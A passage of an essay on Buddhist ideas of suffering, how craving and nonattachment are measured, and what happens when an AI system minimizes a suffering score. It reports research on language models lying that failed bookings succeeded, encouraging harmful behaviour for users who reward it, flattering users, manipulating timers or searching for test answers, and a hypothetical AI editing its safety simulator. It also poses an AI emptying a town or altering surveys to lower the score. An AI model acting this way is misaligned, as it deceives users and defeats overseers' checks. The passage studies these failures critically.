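The comparative part of the argument is more troubling. Baker says the best way to help beings in saṃsāra is to help them out of it. If a system that compares totals were given that priority, a one-in-a-million improvement in the driver's chance of liberation would justify leaving her in pain until she died, because an endless series of future lives contains more dukkha than any single life can. Baker doesn't propose anything like this, and he gives a reason to distrust it, the traditional Buddhist warning that people who try to help others before dealing with their own delusion may deceive themselves, and that the danger grows as the reasoning becomes more complicated. He expects Buddhists to be suspicious even of the calculations that charity evaluators use to compare the cost of saving lives, and a calculation about the driver's next thousand lives would deserve far more suspicion.

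Without rebirth, most of the futility disappears. If the driver has only one life and has the operation at 45, she may benefit from it for half her life. A more modest objection remains, that the operation leaves her craving in place and she will soon find something else to be afraid of losing. That is a good reason to offer her further help, but it doesn't make the operation less worthwhile.

Much then depends on how bad ordinary life is. In *Is Buddhism without rebirth 'nihilism with a happy face'?*, Baker argues against readings of Buddhism on which no unawakened life is worth living because suffering outweighs well-being. If he is right, the years the driver gains can be good for her even though she never meditates. If the pessimistic readings are right and there is no rebirth, death starts to look like a cure for suffering, and that is a much more dangerous conclusion to give an AI than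 the conclusion that helping is futile.

### Whose dukkha counts?

Buddhists extend concern to all sentient beings. In a verse that Baker quotes, the eighth-century monk Śāntideva argues from non-self that since sufferings have no owner, people should prevent them simply because they are suffering. Animals therefore count, although Baker thinks the tradition generally gives them less weight than humans, who can reach awakening in their present lives.

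Baker has also suggested that pain might not be bad for a few species. On his reading of Buddhist psychology, pain is bad only when the one who feels it is averse to it, and aversion requires at least a minimal sense of being someone for whom things can go well or badly. He thinks it extremely plausible that cows, pigs, chickens and fish are averse to their pain, but some worms and insects may not be. An AI that adopted this view might do a great deal to relieve the pain of chickens and nothing for mealworms, even if it was sure that mealworms felt pain.

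The three kinds of dukkha make it hard to defend excluding the mealworm. One of them, plain pain, is a feeling that a liberated person has without craving or aversion, so a mealworm could have it too. Someone who follows *The Arrow* and counts only the reaction to pain as suffering can still leave the mealworm out. The texts support both positions, so an AI's developers would have to choose, and a wrong choice could affect a very large number of animals. Since it is also hard to tell from the outside whether an insect feels aversion or merely withdraws by reflex, it seems safer to count its pain, perhaps at a discount, than to ignore it.

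Whether AI systems could have dukkha themselves is even less certain. They might, because the Buddhist account requires only a chain from feeling to craving and attachment, not a self, and it's not clear that this chain needs a living body. Some AI systems already pursue goals and work around obstacles, which at least resembles craving from the outside. But the chain has to include feeling, and nobody has shown that any AI system feels anything. A chatbot's words about its distress are weak evidence, because it learned from many people who wrote about theirs. The fact that an AI system depends on causes doesn't show that it has conditioned suffering either. As Harris explains, Buddhist writers apply the word dukkha to objects as well as experiences, so even a kettle is dukkha in that sense, though it has no suffering to relieve. The answer depends on whether the system feels, which we can't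 yet tell from how it was built or what it says about itself.

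## Can craving and attachment be measured?

Researchers can roughly measure craving and attachment, mostly by asking people about them. People who report less attachment also tend to report less anxiety and depression, and experiments with meditators suggest that pain can become less unpleasant without becoming less intense. But on several of these measures, someone who feels very little can get the same score as someone who is at peace.

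### Questionnaires about attachment

The best-known questionnaire is the Nonattachment Scale, which the psychologists Baljinder Sahdra, Phillip Shaver and Kirk Warren Brown published in 2010. They collected 135 statements from old and new Buddhist writings and asked nine experts from three Buddhist traditions how well each one matched their understanding of nonattachment. According to *Nonattachment Scale (NAS)* (Devine, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2022), 75 statements were rated consistently well across the traditions. Sahdra's team then tested a shortened list on 382 California students and 511 other American adults, and kept the 30 statements whose ratings correlated most strongly with one another. People rate their agreement from 1 to 6 with statements such as "I am not possessive of the people I love."

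*Psychometric Properties of the Spanish Version of the Nonattachment Scale (NAS)* (Feliu-Soler, Soler and colleagues, 2016) compared nonattachment scores in three groups in Spain. The 355 meditators averaged 4.92, the 270 people who had never meditated averaged 4.44, and 39 patients with borderline personality disorder, which involves intense and unstable emotions, averaged 3.02. Most people would expect that order, but the patients were about twelve years younger than the meditators, and older people generally scored higher. Years of practice accounted for only about 2% of the variation in scores, and that link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for age.

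It is also unclear how far the scale measures attachment rather than general mental health. Among the people who had never meditated, scores correlated at −0.53 with depression (−1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none) and even more strongly, at 0.73, with "decentering", the ability to watch one's thoughts and feelings as passing events. When Feliu-Soler and colleagues allowed for decentering, mindfulness and background, the scale explained only another 2.3% of the variation in depression. The 30 statements also did not fit well with the idea that they all measure one thing. The original team had reported a good fit, but only after combining the statements into groups, which tends to make the fit look better than it is.

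Researchers don't fully agree on what nonattachment is, either. *Understanding Non Attachment* (2024) contrasts an older ideal of giving up possessions and even family with a newer one of relating flexibly to whatever happens. A monk who left his children might count as nonattached under the older ideal, and a father who adores his children but lets them move abroad might count under the newer one. The scale follows the newer ideal. In *Enhancing Traumatic Stress Recovery Through Nonattachment Principles*, the reviewers had to choose their own definition before deciding which studies to include.

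Equanimity, an even-minded attitude toward pleasant and unpleasant things alike, is closely related to nonattachment. Rogers, Shires and Cayoun (2020), in *Development and Validation of the Equanimity Scale-16*, introduced a 16-item questionnaire with two parts, one on accepting experiences and the other on not reacting to them. When Xiao, Xu and Hu (2025), in *Confirmation and Validation of a Chinese version of the Equanimity Scale*, gave it to 569 Chinese students, they had to drop six items, and the other ten didn't divide into the two expected parts. They recommend developing a better tool. Li, Hou and Yang (2025), in *The Chinese 14-Item Equanimity Scale for Adolescents*, kept 14 items in a study of 4,206 participants. If acceptance and non-reactivity are separate in one population but not in another, the same total score may mean different things in each.

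### Asking about desires as they happen

People can also report what they are experiencing now or experienced in the last hour, rather than generalizing about themselves as they do in questionnaires like these. Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues used this method, called experience sampling, in 2012 to study everyday desires, and other psychologists have adapted their procedure.

*No evidence for a reciprocal relationship between daily self-control failures and addictive behavior* describes one version, in which participants carried a study phone for seven days. The phone sounded eight alarms a day at random times, and after each one participants reported whether they had felt a desire in the past hour, what kind it was and how strong, whether it conflicted with anything else they wanted, whether they tried to resist it and whether they acted on it. The researchers collected reports from 331 people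 at the start, 240 of them three years later and 170 after six years.

A smoker who is trying to quit might report at 3:10 on a Tuesday that she wanted a cigarette badly, tried to resist and smoked it anyway. A week of such reports would show which desires trouble her and when, without relying on her memory months later. An AI could use these reports to help her.

But the method measures how strong a desire is, not whether the person demands that it come true. *The Qwantify app dataset*, which contains reports of everyday desires, follows a common definition in psychology that treats craving as desire at its most intense. The alarms would also miss much of attachment, because people rarely notice wanting what they already have. For example, a man sitting at home when the alarm goes off doesn't feel a desire for his house, even if losing it would devastate him.

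### Rating pain twice

Pain researchers ask people to rate both how intense a pain is and how unpleasant it is, which is roughly like the distinction between the Buddha's two arrows. In principle, pain can be intense without bothering someone much, just as music can be loud without being annoying.

*Mechanism of Action of Mindfulness-Based Interventions for Pain Relief* summarizes a 2013 experiment in which Antoine Lutz and colleagues applied heat of up to 49°C to the left wrists of 14 long-term meditators and 14 people with no meditation experience. The two groups rated the pain as similarly intense, but the meditators found it less unpleasant. Scans showed that the meditators had less activity before the pain in brain regions associated with anxiety, and more activity during it in regions that respond to important events. This suggests that they dreaded the pain less and weren't shutting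 it out.

Zorn and colleagues found much the same in 27 Tibetan Buddhist practitioners. *Mindfulness, cognition, and long-term meditators* reports that they had meditated for an average of 41,357 hours, about fourteen years of eight-hour days. Among both practitioners and novices, those who catastrophized less about pain found it less unpleasant but not less intense. According to *Mind-body practices, interoception and pain*, the best predictor of lower unpleasantness was the ability to keep some distance from one's thoughts, such as by seeing "I can't bear this" as just a passing thought.

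Of the measures so far, the gap between the two ratings comes closest to measuring the second arrow. It also helps avoid mistaking one kind of numbness for progress, because a numbing cream would lower both ratings. A system could ask the anxious patient from the blood test for both ratings after each needle to check whether she was learning to suffer less.

But the studies' samples are small, and people who meditate for 40,000 hours may have been unusual before they began. They also know what answers their teachers would hope for. The participants had agreed to a brief pain that they knew would end, which is very different from cancer or a bereavement. Intensity doesn't always stay the same, either. *The neural mechanisms of mindfulness-based pain relief* reports Grant and Rainville's finding that experienced Zen practitioners needed more heat than other people before they reported the same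 level of pain. And some patients on morphine say the pain is still there but no longer bothers them. Their ratings would show a gap like the meditators', though they have had no training and the gap may disappear when the drug wears off.

### Brain scans and AI

In 2023, the neuroscientists Leonie Koban, Tor Wager and Hedy Kober published a pattern of brain activity that predicts how strongly people crave drugs or food when they look at pictures of them. They found the pattern by training a program on the participants' own craving ratings, so it still depends on self-report. It might help with someone who can't answer or has a reason to lie, but it can't show that people in general are wrong about their cravings. It also covers only a small part of what Buddhists mean by craving. Nobody has a comparable scan for attachment to a political opinion, for example.

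Developers have also trained AI systems to estimate stress or depression from people's messages, voices and wristband readings. These systems can detect changes without interrupting anyone, but they usually learn from questionnaires or diagnoses. *Psychological distress, digital behavioral risks, and physical activity* used machine learning to predict well-being, but all six of its instruments were questionnaires, so the program was predicting people's answers to some questions from their answers to others. Replacing some of those questions with voice recordings might improve the predictions, but the target would still be a questionnaire score. If that questionnaire can't distinguish peace from numbness, a system that learns from it probably won't either.

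Measuring distress is also different from measuring craving. A system that measured only distress would rate the shopping assistant well, since a shopper who has just bought the shoes she wanted will probably sound cheerful.

### Attachment that people don't notice

People often don't know how attached they are to something until they lose it. A man might sincerely agree that he isn't possessive of the things he owns, then lie awake for two nights after a neighbor scratches his car. The instructions for the Nonattachment Scale are to describe your real experience rather than what you think it should be. The man followed them, but his answer missed his attachment to the car because it hadn't been scratched yet.

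The Buddhist account makes this kind of mistake likely, because it traces craving to ignorance and counts views of oneself among the things people cling to. A person can therefore be attached to the idea of being unattached. *Letting Go of Self* (Whitehead, Bates and colleagues, 2018) presents a seven-item questionnaire to measure how far people are free of fixation on ideas about themselves, developed first with 445 people and then with samples of 388 and 338. The questionnaire was consistent, and people's answers were fairly stable over time. But someone who is proud of having let go of their ego would presumably score very well each time they took it, so consistent and stable answers don't rule out this mistake.

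Becoming more observant could also make scores worse, just as the bus driver might report more suffering if she took up meditation. Consistent with this, Feliu-Soler and colleagues found that, after adjusting for other aspects of mindfulness, people who paid more attention to their sensations and surroundings reported slightly more anxiety and stress. Perhaps they were noticing anxiety that others miss, or perhaps anxious people watch themselves more closely. We can't tell which from a survey taken at one time.

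Self-reports still have some value. In 2015, Sahdra and colleagues found that classmates were more likely to name adolescents as helpful and kind if those adolescents had scored higher for nonattachment. The classmates hadn't seen the questionnaires, so the scores can't be mere self-flattery. But the classmates' answers measured kindness, which is a likely result of nonattachment rather than nonattachment itself.

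### Craving and the desire to act

Even if we could measure desire accurately, we would have to exclude some desires to measure craving. Buddhists distinguish craving from chanda, a desire to act that can be wholesome. A person needs this kind of desire to meditate or to help anyone.

An early discourse in the *Saṁyutta Nikāya* discusses this puzzle. A brahmin called Uṇṇābha asks Ānanda, the Buddha's attendant, what the purpose of the training is. Ānanda answers that it is to abandon desire, and that a person uses desire, among other things, to do so. Uṇṇābha objects that this would never end, since nobody can use desire to get rid of desire. Ānanda asks whether he had wanted to come to the park that day, and whether that desire subsided when he arrived. Uṇṇābha answers yes to both.

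This answers Uṇṇābha's objection, but it is a weak test for telling the two kinds of desire apart. Ānanda uses the same word, chanda, for the desire that people should abandon and the one that helps them do it. A smoker's desire for a cigarette also subsides once she has one, though it soon comes back.

Suppose a nurse badly wants to get a frightened patient ready for surgery by noon and skips lunch to do it. Another nurse works just as hard because she can't stand the thought of the surgeon finding her unprepared. If their phones prompted them at 11:40 to report what they desired, both might report a strong desire that conflicted with eating. A camera and a wristband wouldn't distinguish them either, because both would be hurrying down the same corridor with fast heartbeats.

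The difference would be easier to see if the surgeon canceled. The first nurse might be annoyed for a minute and then go to explain things to the patient, while the second might be relieved, or furious about the wasted effort. Researchers can use a questionnaire to ask about such cases in advance. Feliu-Soler and colleagues mention one from the early 1990s, McIntosh and Martin's Linking Inventory, which measures how far people believe their happiness depends on getting what they want. This belief is closer to the Buddhist idea of a demand than the strength of a desire is. But people have to predict how they would react to disappointment, and the man with the car would have predicted wrongly.

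A system that counted both nurses' desires as craving might try to calm them both down. The patient would be the first to notice.

### Near enemies

The fifth-century commentator Buddhaghosa worried about states of mind that people mistake for better ones. In *The Path of Purification*, he describes four attitudes that Buddhists cultivate toward other beings: lovingkindness, compassion, joy in others' happiness, and equanimity. Each has a "far enemy", which is roughly its opposite, and a "near enemy", which resembles it. The far enemy of lovingkindness is ill will. Its near enemy is greedy affection, which resembles lovingkindness because both involve seeing what is good in someone. The near enemy of compassion is sorrow over one's own losses, and the near enemy of joy in others' happiness is delight in one's own gains.

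The near enemy of equanimity is the indifference of someone who doesn't understand what is happening. An equanimous person and an indifferent one may both stay calm when they hear bad news. Anger would be easy to detect in either of them, but an observer can't tell from calm alone whether it comes from equanimity or indifference.

Several modern measures of equanimity are open to this mistake. For the *PROMISE* model, researchers asked people how often they had felt eleven emotions in the past six months, including anger, sadness, yearning and pride, and scored less frequent emotions as greater equanimity. A person with severe emotional numbness could therefore score very high.

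*The Effects of Dose, Practice Habits, and Objects of Focus* (Cearns and Clark, 2023) used mood reports from the meditation app Insight Timer. The 10,409 participants, from 103 countries, completed 289,630 sessions and reported their mood before each one by choosing one of five icons, from "terrible" to "great". Cearns and Clark calculated equanimity from how much a person's mood varied over five sessions, with less variation giving a higher score. Someone who chose "bad" five times in a row would therefore get the highest possible score. Cearns and Clark allowed for average mood when they analysed how equanimity changed with practice, which makes the overall trend more trustworthy but doesn't change that person's score.

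Juneau, Pellerin and colleagues (2020), in *Reliability and validity of an equanimity questionnaire*, tested a 14-item scale on 265 adults in France. Part of it measures what they call hedonic independence, meaning that pleasant things don't control what a person does. People score higher if they disagree that they get very excited about a gift or something they are looking forward to. Higher scorers reported fewer addictive behaviors, as Buddhists would hope, but they were also less likely to respond to a bad event by thinking about what to do next. That second correlation was modest, about −0.29. Calm people may need fewer plans, or some of the high scorers may have given up.

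The Nonattachment Scale does better here because several of its statements are about *enjoying* things without needing them to last. Someone who enjoys nothing should disagree with those. Asking how people feel about others also helps. In *Assessing Equanimity in a Thai Buddhist Context*, Siriuyanont and Wiwattanapantuwong (2026) refer to Buddhaghosa's distinction and warn that people in Thailand, where equanimity is a familiar idea, may confuse it with indifference. They gave 437 people a Thai version of the 16-item scale and questions about the four attitudes. People with higher equanimity reported more kindness, compassion and joy, and less anger, cruelty and indifference, so the scale as a whole doesn't seem to measure indifference. But the kind attitudes correlated more strongly with the acceptance part of the scale (0.42) than with the non-reactivity part (0.22). A system that used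 only the non-reactivity questions would get much less information about whether a calm person still cared about anyone.

### Two people with the same score

Suppose a gardener who is at peace and an accountant who has felt almost nothing since his brother died each carry a study phone for a week and answer 50 alarms. Each reports a desire ten times, with an average strength of 2 out of 7. *Longitudinal evidence that Event Related Potential measures of self-regulation do not predict everyday goal pursuit* describes an initial plan to count "no desire" as 0, which would give each of them an average of 0.4. Neither gets very excited about presents, and each picks the same icon whenever the app asks about their mood, so none of these measures distinguishes the gardener's peace from the accountant's numbness.

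Watching how someone takes a loss worked as a test for the bus driver, but it doesn't help much here, because neither the gardener nor the accountant loses sleep over one. When a storm flattens the gardener's greenhouse, she looks at it for a while and starts picking up the glass. When someone steals the accountant's bicycle, he shrugs.

It would be more useful to watch how they respond when something *good* happens. The gardener is delighted by the first strawberries of the year and gives most of them away. The accountant eats a bowl of them while reading his email and couldn't say afterward whether they were sweet. When a neighbor breaks her hip, the gardener drives her to her appointments, while the accountant means to call and doesn't. Over a few months, an observer would also notice that the accountant has stopped opening his mail.

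One could also ask each of them whether they would want to go back to how they felt before, but the answer depends partly on what people think has happened to them. *Buddhist meditation and changes in the Sense of Self* (Lindahl and Britton, 2019) describes Buddhist meditators who reported difficulties with their practice. Some had lost the sense that their thoughts or actions were their own. The meditators interpreted such changes as Buddhist insight or as depersonalization, a psychiatric symptom in which people feel detached from themselves. The changes could be pleasant or distressing, and could help people function or make it harder. A meditator who believes she has had an insight may therefore say she is glad of a change that makes it hard for her to look after her children.

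None of these signs is decisive on its own. A hermit at peace might do very little that anyone could see, and an exhausted man caring for his mother might do everything right and feel nothing. But together the signs would usually distinguish the gardener from the accountant, at least well enough to suggest that he see a doctor. An AI system that talked with them both for a year, with their permission, could pick up most of these signs. It would have to know them much as a friend does, and the result would not be a single number.

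Another discourse in the *Saṁyutta Nikāya* gives similar advice. King Pasenadi bows to a group of passing ascetics and tells the Buddha that they must be among the liberated people of the world. The Buddha answers that this is hard to know, because one has to live with people to learn about their virtue and see them in trouble to learn how steady they are, and both take a long time and close attention. The king then admits that the ascetics are his spies in disguise.

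## What goes wrong when a measure of suffering is minimized?

A questionnaire that can't distinguish peace from numbness may be useful to a doctor who knows the patient. It becomes dangerous when an AI system tries to lower the score, because numbness may be easier to produce than peace. Better questionnaires would only partly solve this, as an example with made-up numbers shows.

### Four ways to lower a number

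Suppose a hundred people in a town each want ten hours of company a week and get six. Each person has a gap of 4 between what they want and what they have, which is stress as Doctor and colleagues define it, and the town's total is 400. An AI system has the objective of making the reported total as low as possible, and it has four options:

| What the system does | Actual total | Reported total |
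|---|---|---|
| Finds four more hours of company for fifty of the people | 200 | 200 |
| Persuades everyone to want only 6.4 hours | 40 | 40 |
| Alters the survey so that every answer comes in as 0 | 400 | 0 |
| Leaves the town with no people in it | 0 | 0 |

The last two options tie for best. Persuading people to want less comes next, and finding them company, presumably what the town wanted, comes last. If the objective also penalized the system's effort, altering the survey would probably be the single best option, since editing a database is much less work than finding 200 hours of company.

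Making the system more intelligent doesn't change this order, which depends only on the numbers, but it does change which options the system can carry out. A simple scheduling program can only arrange lunches, and everyone is pleased with it. A more capable system with the same objective could get into the survey database. The scheduling program's good record is therefore weak evidence about how its successor would behave, because the program couldn't have done anything worse.

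### Goodhart's law

Economists and computer scientists know this problem as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who described it in 1975 when writing about monetary policy. The usual wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of AI agents, lists four mechanisms behind the law, which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had distinguished. All four could affect the distress ratings at the blood-test clinic:

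- *Regressional.* The ratings are partly luck. A health service that copies its best-rated clinic will copy some things that made no difference.
- *Extremal.* The ratings track distress in the ordinary range but not at the extremes. If every patient gives a 0, someone has probably sedated them.
- *Causal.* Calm patients tend to arrive early, so the clinic tells everyone to arrive early. The nervous ones now spend longer in the waiting room.
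- *Adversarial.* Someone manipulates the ratings, for example by having the nurse watch while patients fill in the form.

If ratings were only noisy, getting better ratings would still help. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) works out the case where the noise is independent of the true value and both are normally distributed. If the noise varies as much as the true value does, on average half of any improvement in the ratings is real.

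The other mechanisms can leave patients worse off. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024), whether optimizing a measure is useless or harmful depends on how rare its very large errors are. Harm becomes likely when they are not rare enough. This is a problem for distress ratings because some of their largest errors come with the best scores. For example, a patient who is unconscious or too frightened to complain may be recorded as having little distress.

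### Pushing a measure too far

Gao and colleagues measured this effect in language models. Developers often train such models with a reward model, a program that has learned to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Because human judgments are expensive, the team used a large reward model instead of people and called its scores the "gold" reward. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, trained smaller reward models on 90% of the pairs, and kept the rest for testing. Then they optimized a language model to score well on a smaller reward model and used the large one to check whether its answers had improved.

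The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the smaller model's score kept improving. When the language model wrote many answers and the smaller reward model picked the best, the gold score followed this formula:

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $d$ measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's original behavior. The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly further optimization reduces it. Quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance, $d = \alpha/\beta$. With reinforcement learning, the penalty grows more slowly, with the logarithm of $d$.

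A program stood in for people in this experiment, and Gao and colleagues did not think their models were capable enough to manipulate the measure deliberately. But later work supports the basic result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar pattern for training methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) adds that performance can fall while the score rises, and that developers may be unable to tell from the information available during training. A clinic in that position would see its distress ratings improve every month and have no reason to stop optimizing for them.

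### Pleasing the person who gives the score

A measure of suffering usually comes from a person, whom the system can influence. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked it to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to tell them the booking had gone through, or to talk them out of traveling.

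In another setting, users talked to the model as they would to a therapist, and some wanted encouragement to do things like take drugs. The model learned to give it when every user rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% did, it learned to recognize those users and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language barely detected the change. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to prevent it, even when they made up three quarters of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the model replaced its lies with subtler attempts to discourage users from booking.

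Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behavior, so the experiment doesn't show how often real users would. But some plausibly would, and a distress rating could reward the same behavior. A man who is trying to stop drinking may feel much better tonight if someone tells him that one more evening of drinking won't matter, but his craving will be no weaker tomorrow.

Researchers have already used something close to a distress rating as a training reward. In *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a language model talked with simulated users who each had a personality, a problem and a hidden intention. After every reply, the simulated user updated an emotion score from 0 to 100, and the final score became the model's reward. The model's average on a test of emotional support rose from 13.3 to 79.2, and the share of conversations that ended very badly fell from 76%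 to 9%. However, the test used the same kind of simulated user as the training.

Wang and colleagues hoped that a varied group of users would discourage reward hacking, in which a system raises its score by exploiting flaws in the measure. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that 24.6% of those users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers trained models with different shares of such users, from none to half, and tested the models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's members had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

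Before training, the model cleared about 34% of the at-fault posters. That figure rose by three or four points for every ten percentage points of validation-seekers in training, and stayed about the same when there were none. Asking for honesty helped only a little. In the models trained with about a quarter or half validation-seekers, the rise was 11 points for at-fault posters who asked to be told if they were wrong and 13 for those who made no request. So, at least in a small model with simulated users, whether rewarding good feelings produces flattery depends on what makes the users feel good.

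A man who shouted at his sister may want to hear that she deserved it. Hearing this relieves his distress and so improves his emotion score. In Buddhist terms, it also strengthens his attachment to a flattering view of himself, which the score doesn't measure.

### What flattery does to people

Experiments with people suggest that such relief may have a downside. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran five studies with 3,075 participants. In the longest, 1,364 people were split into four groups for three weeks. Three groups discussed personal matters every other day with a chatbot, which was flattering, neutral or challenging depending on the group. The fourth had no chatbot.

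People who used the flattering chatbot felt better and more understood after their conversations than those who used the neutral one. They spent about as much time with other people but were less satisfied with that time (an average of 5.51 on a seven-point scale, against 5.70). The chatbot seems to have made friends and family look less understanding by comparison. A system that measured only distress at the end of each chat would have missed this and rated the flattering version best.

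The effect was small and was measured over only three weeks. But people may not correct the problem themselves. In a separate study, 500 participants tried all three chatbot styles without labels, and 54.6% said the flattering one was the one they most wanted to keep using.

The evidence on emotional dependence is weaker. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarizes a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues in which heavier users were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. The assigned conditions made no significant difference, so perhaps lonely people use chatbots more. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), about 1.4% of the discussion among ChatGPT users concerned addiction, and some users compared their need for its approval to an addiction. That percentage doesn't measure how common the problem is, but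 a system meant to reduce dukkha ought not to create this sort of craving.

### Tampering with the reward

Flattery improves a score by changing how someone feels, whereas reward tampering means interfering with whatever produces the reward, for example by altering the town's survey. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI that maintains the software for a power grid and has to minimize outages while passing safety simulations. Most outages happen because the grid shuts down to protect itself when a sensor reading is too high. The AI raises the limits that trigger these shutdowns and edits the simulator so that its code still passes. Outages become less frequent until there is a catastrophic blackout.

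Pain often makes people protect an injury. A system that minimized pain reports could score well by blocking the pain, but people would then lose that warning.

The best evidence that AI systems take such shortcuts comes from programming, where tests score a model's work automatically. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of the field, cites reports by METR, which evaluates AI models, that leading models used cached answers or manipulated the timer that measured their performance. It also cites a comparison of two related models from the company DeepSeek. The model with extra reinforcement learning exploited flaws in 13.9% of cases, compared with 0.6% for the model without it. This suggests that the extra training contributed, though the review warns against inferring a general trend from comparisons between models.

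Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave leading models programming problems in an environment where the answers could not leak. Nearly all of them still searched for the answers, first in the project's history and then in the rest of the file system. They did this mostly on the hardest problems. Gui attributes this searching to a habit learned in training environments where the answers were available. If a system meant to reduce suffering behaved similarly, it would take most of its shortcuts with the people who were hardest to help.

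That remains a guess, because nobody in these studies trained a model to reduce dukkha. Passing a software test is also a much narrower task than caring for someone, and searching a disk for answers is less serious than drugging a patient. We can't infer from these experiments how often a suffering-reducing system would cheat, but they are a good reason for its developers to check before assuming that it won't.

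### Would better measurement solve the problem?

Better measurement would help. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on more comparisons led to higher gold scores, while those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Developers can also repair particular weaknesses. *HARVE* (2026) tests eight reward models on 1,203 pairs of answers, one good and one that only looks good, and finds that the models fail severely on some kinds of trick. A small adjustment made them more robust without retraining.

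But the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is how far the system may move from its original behavior (the square of $d$ in the earlier formula). If data is the limit, doubling the improvement takes four times the logarithm. A developer who started with 1,000 comparisons would need about a trillion. Letting the system move further without more data wouldn't help, and could bring back the decline that Gao and colleagues observed.

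A better measure can also make a system more persuasive. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward that adapts to each stage of a conversation. Models trained with it scored higher on three tests of emotional support, but according to the paper, the training may also make them more persuasive.

Even perfect measurement would fix only part of the town's problem. If nobody could alter the survey, tampering would leave the total at 400 and rank last. Emptying the town would still score 0, persuasion 40 and company 200. Emptying the town and persuasion both reduce the gap, so a more accurate survey would not worsen their scores. Measuring dukkha instead of the gap might help the town distinguish people who have become content from people who have been worn down, but it would not rule out emptying the town unless the dead are reborn elsewhere.

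### Would a system that understood the goal behave better?

An AI clever enough to alter the survey would probably also know that the townspeople wanted company, but knowing what people meant doesn't make a system aim at it. An accountant can likewise know the purpose of a tax and still look for loopholes.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) provides some direct evidence of this. Its prompts described several ways to cheat on programming tasks, and models learned to use them during training. Telling the models not to cheat delayed and reduced the cheating but didn't prevent it. One model correctly identified the tricks as reward hacks, then described its own use of them as a way to prevent reward hacking.

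Zhang and colleagues' models could still identify who was at fault about as well as before training, but they had become more likely to excuse everyone. When Williams and colleagues let their model reason privately before it answered, its reasoning almost never kept it from encouraging harmful behavior, and usually presented the encouragement as good for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer, but the result gives reason to doubt that expressing concern for well-being will keep a system honest.

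Understanding can help more if developers make it part of the goal, so that the system tries to do what people mean when they ask it to reduce suffering instead of minimizing a number. A language model has learned a lot about what people mean from human writing, and would probably reject an empty town as a solution without being told to. But this changes the system's objective as well as its intelligence. Developers would still need to reward the system for doing what people mean, and it could learn to get the reward without doing so.

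Marklund and colleagues argue that the difficulty is general. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system with a fixed goal about outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply a great deal of information about what they want. The required amount is at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{Bern}(v)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(b)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the chance that a capable system could bring about the most achievable outcome, $v$ is the safety threshold, and $b$ is roughly how well things would go if the system pursued an arbitrary goal. The second factor measures how far apart $v$ and $b$ are, treating each as the probability of a yes-or-no event.

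How worrying this is depends on how large the minimum is. If $p$ is one in a million, $v$ is 0.5 and $b$ is 0.01, it is about 2.3 million bits, which is less data than a typical phone photo. Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be astronomically larger, because describing even one outcome in detail could take terabytes and most outcomes would be unreachable. Their main proof also assumes that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. A system that understood people could generalize, since someone who objects to sedation will probably object to a slightly different sedative. Marklund and colleagues offer a second proof that allows for groups of similar outcomes, and argue that the requirement would still be very large.

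The town could forbid the system to touch the survey, and then forbid each new workaround as it appeared. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually fix any failure they have identified, but doubt that they could list every failure in advance. They suggest limiting how capable the system is or how hard it optimizes, which can keep it safe and still useful. They also suggest, as future work, letting the system keep learning what people want while it acts. The town could then object to leaflets about needing less company, as long as the leaflets hadn't persuaded everyone.

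## Would an AI that minimizes suffering have reason to end life?

An AI that cared only about minimizing suffering would have a reason to end life, because a world with no one in it has no suffering. Emptying the town still scored 0 when nobody could tamper with the survey, so better measurement wouldn't remove the reason. Whether the AI acted on it would depend on what else its designers had made it care about and what it could do. Philosophers debated this extinction argument long before anyone worried about building such a system, and they disagree about which step to reject.

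### The benevolent world-exploder

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that people who are suffering have a moral claim to help, while people who are doing well have no similar claim to more happiness. He therefore proposed minimizing avoidable suffering instead of maximizing happiness.

R. N. Smart (1958), in *Negative Utilitarianism*, replied with the example of a ruler who has a weapon that can kill everyone instantly and painlessly. His argument runs roughly as follows:

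1. The right act is whichever one leads to the least suffering.
2. If people go on living, some of them will suffer.
3. The weapon kills painlessly, so using it causes no suffering.
4. Nobody suffers after death, and nobody will be born later to suffer.
5. So the ruler ought to use the weapon.

Smart called such a ruler a "benevolent world-exploder". He thought the act would be wicked, and so he rejected the first premise.

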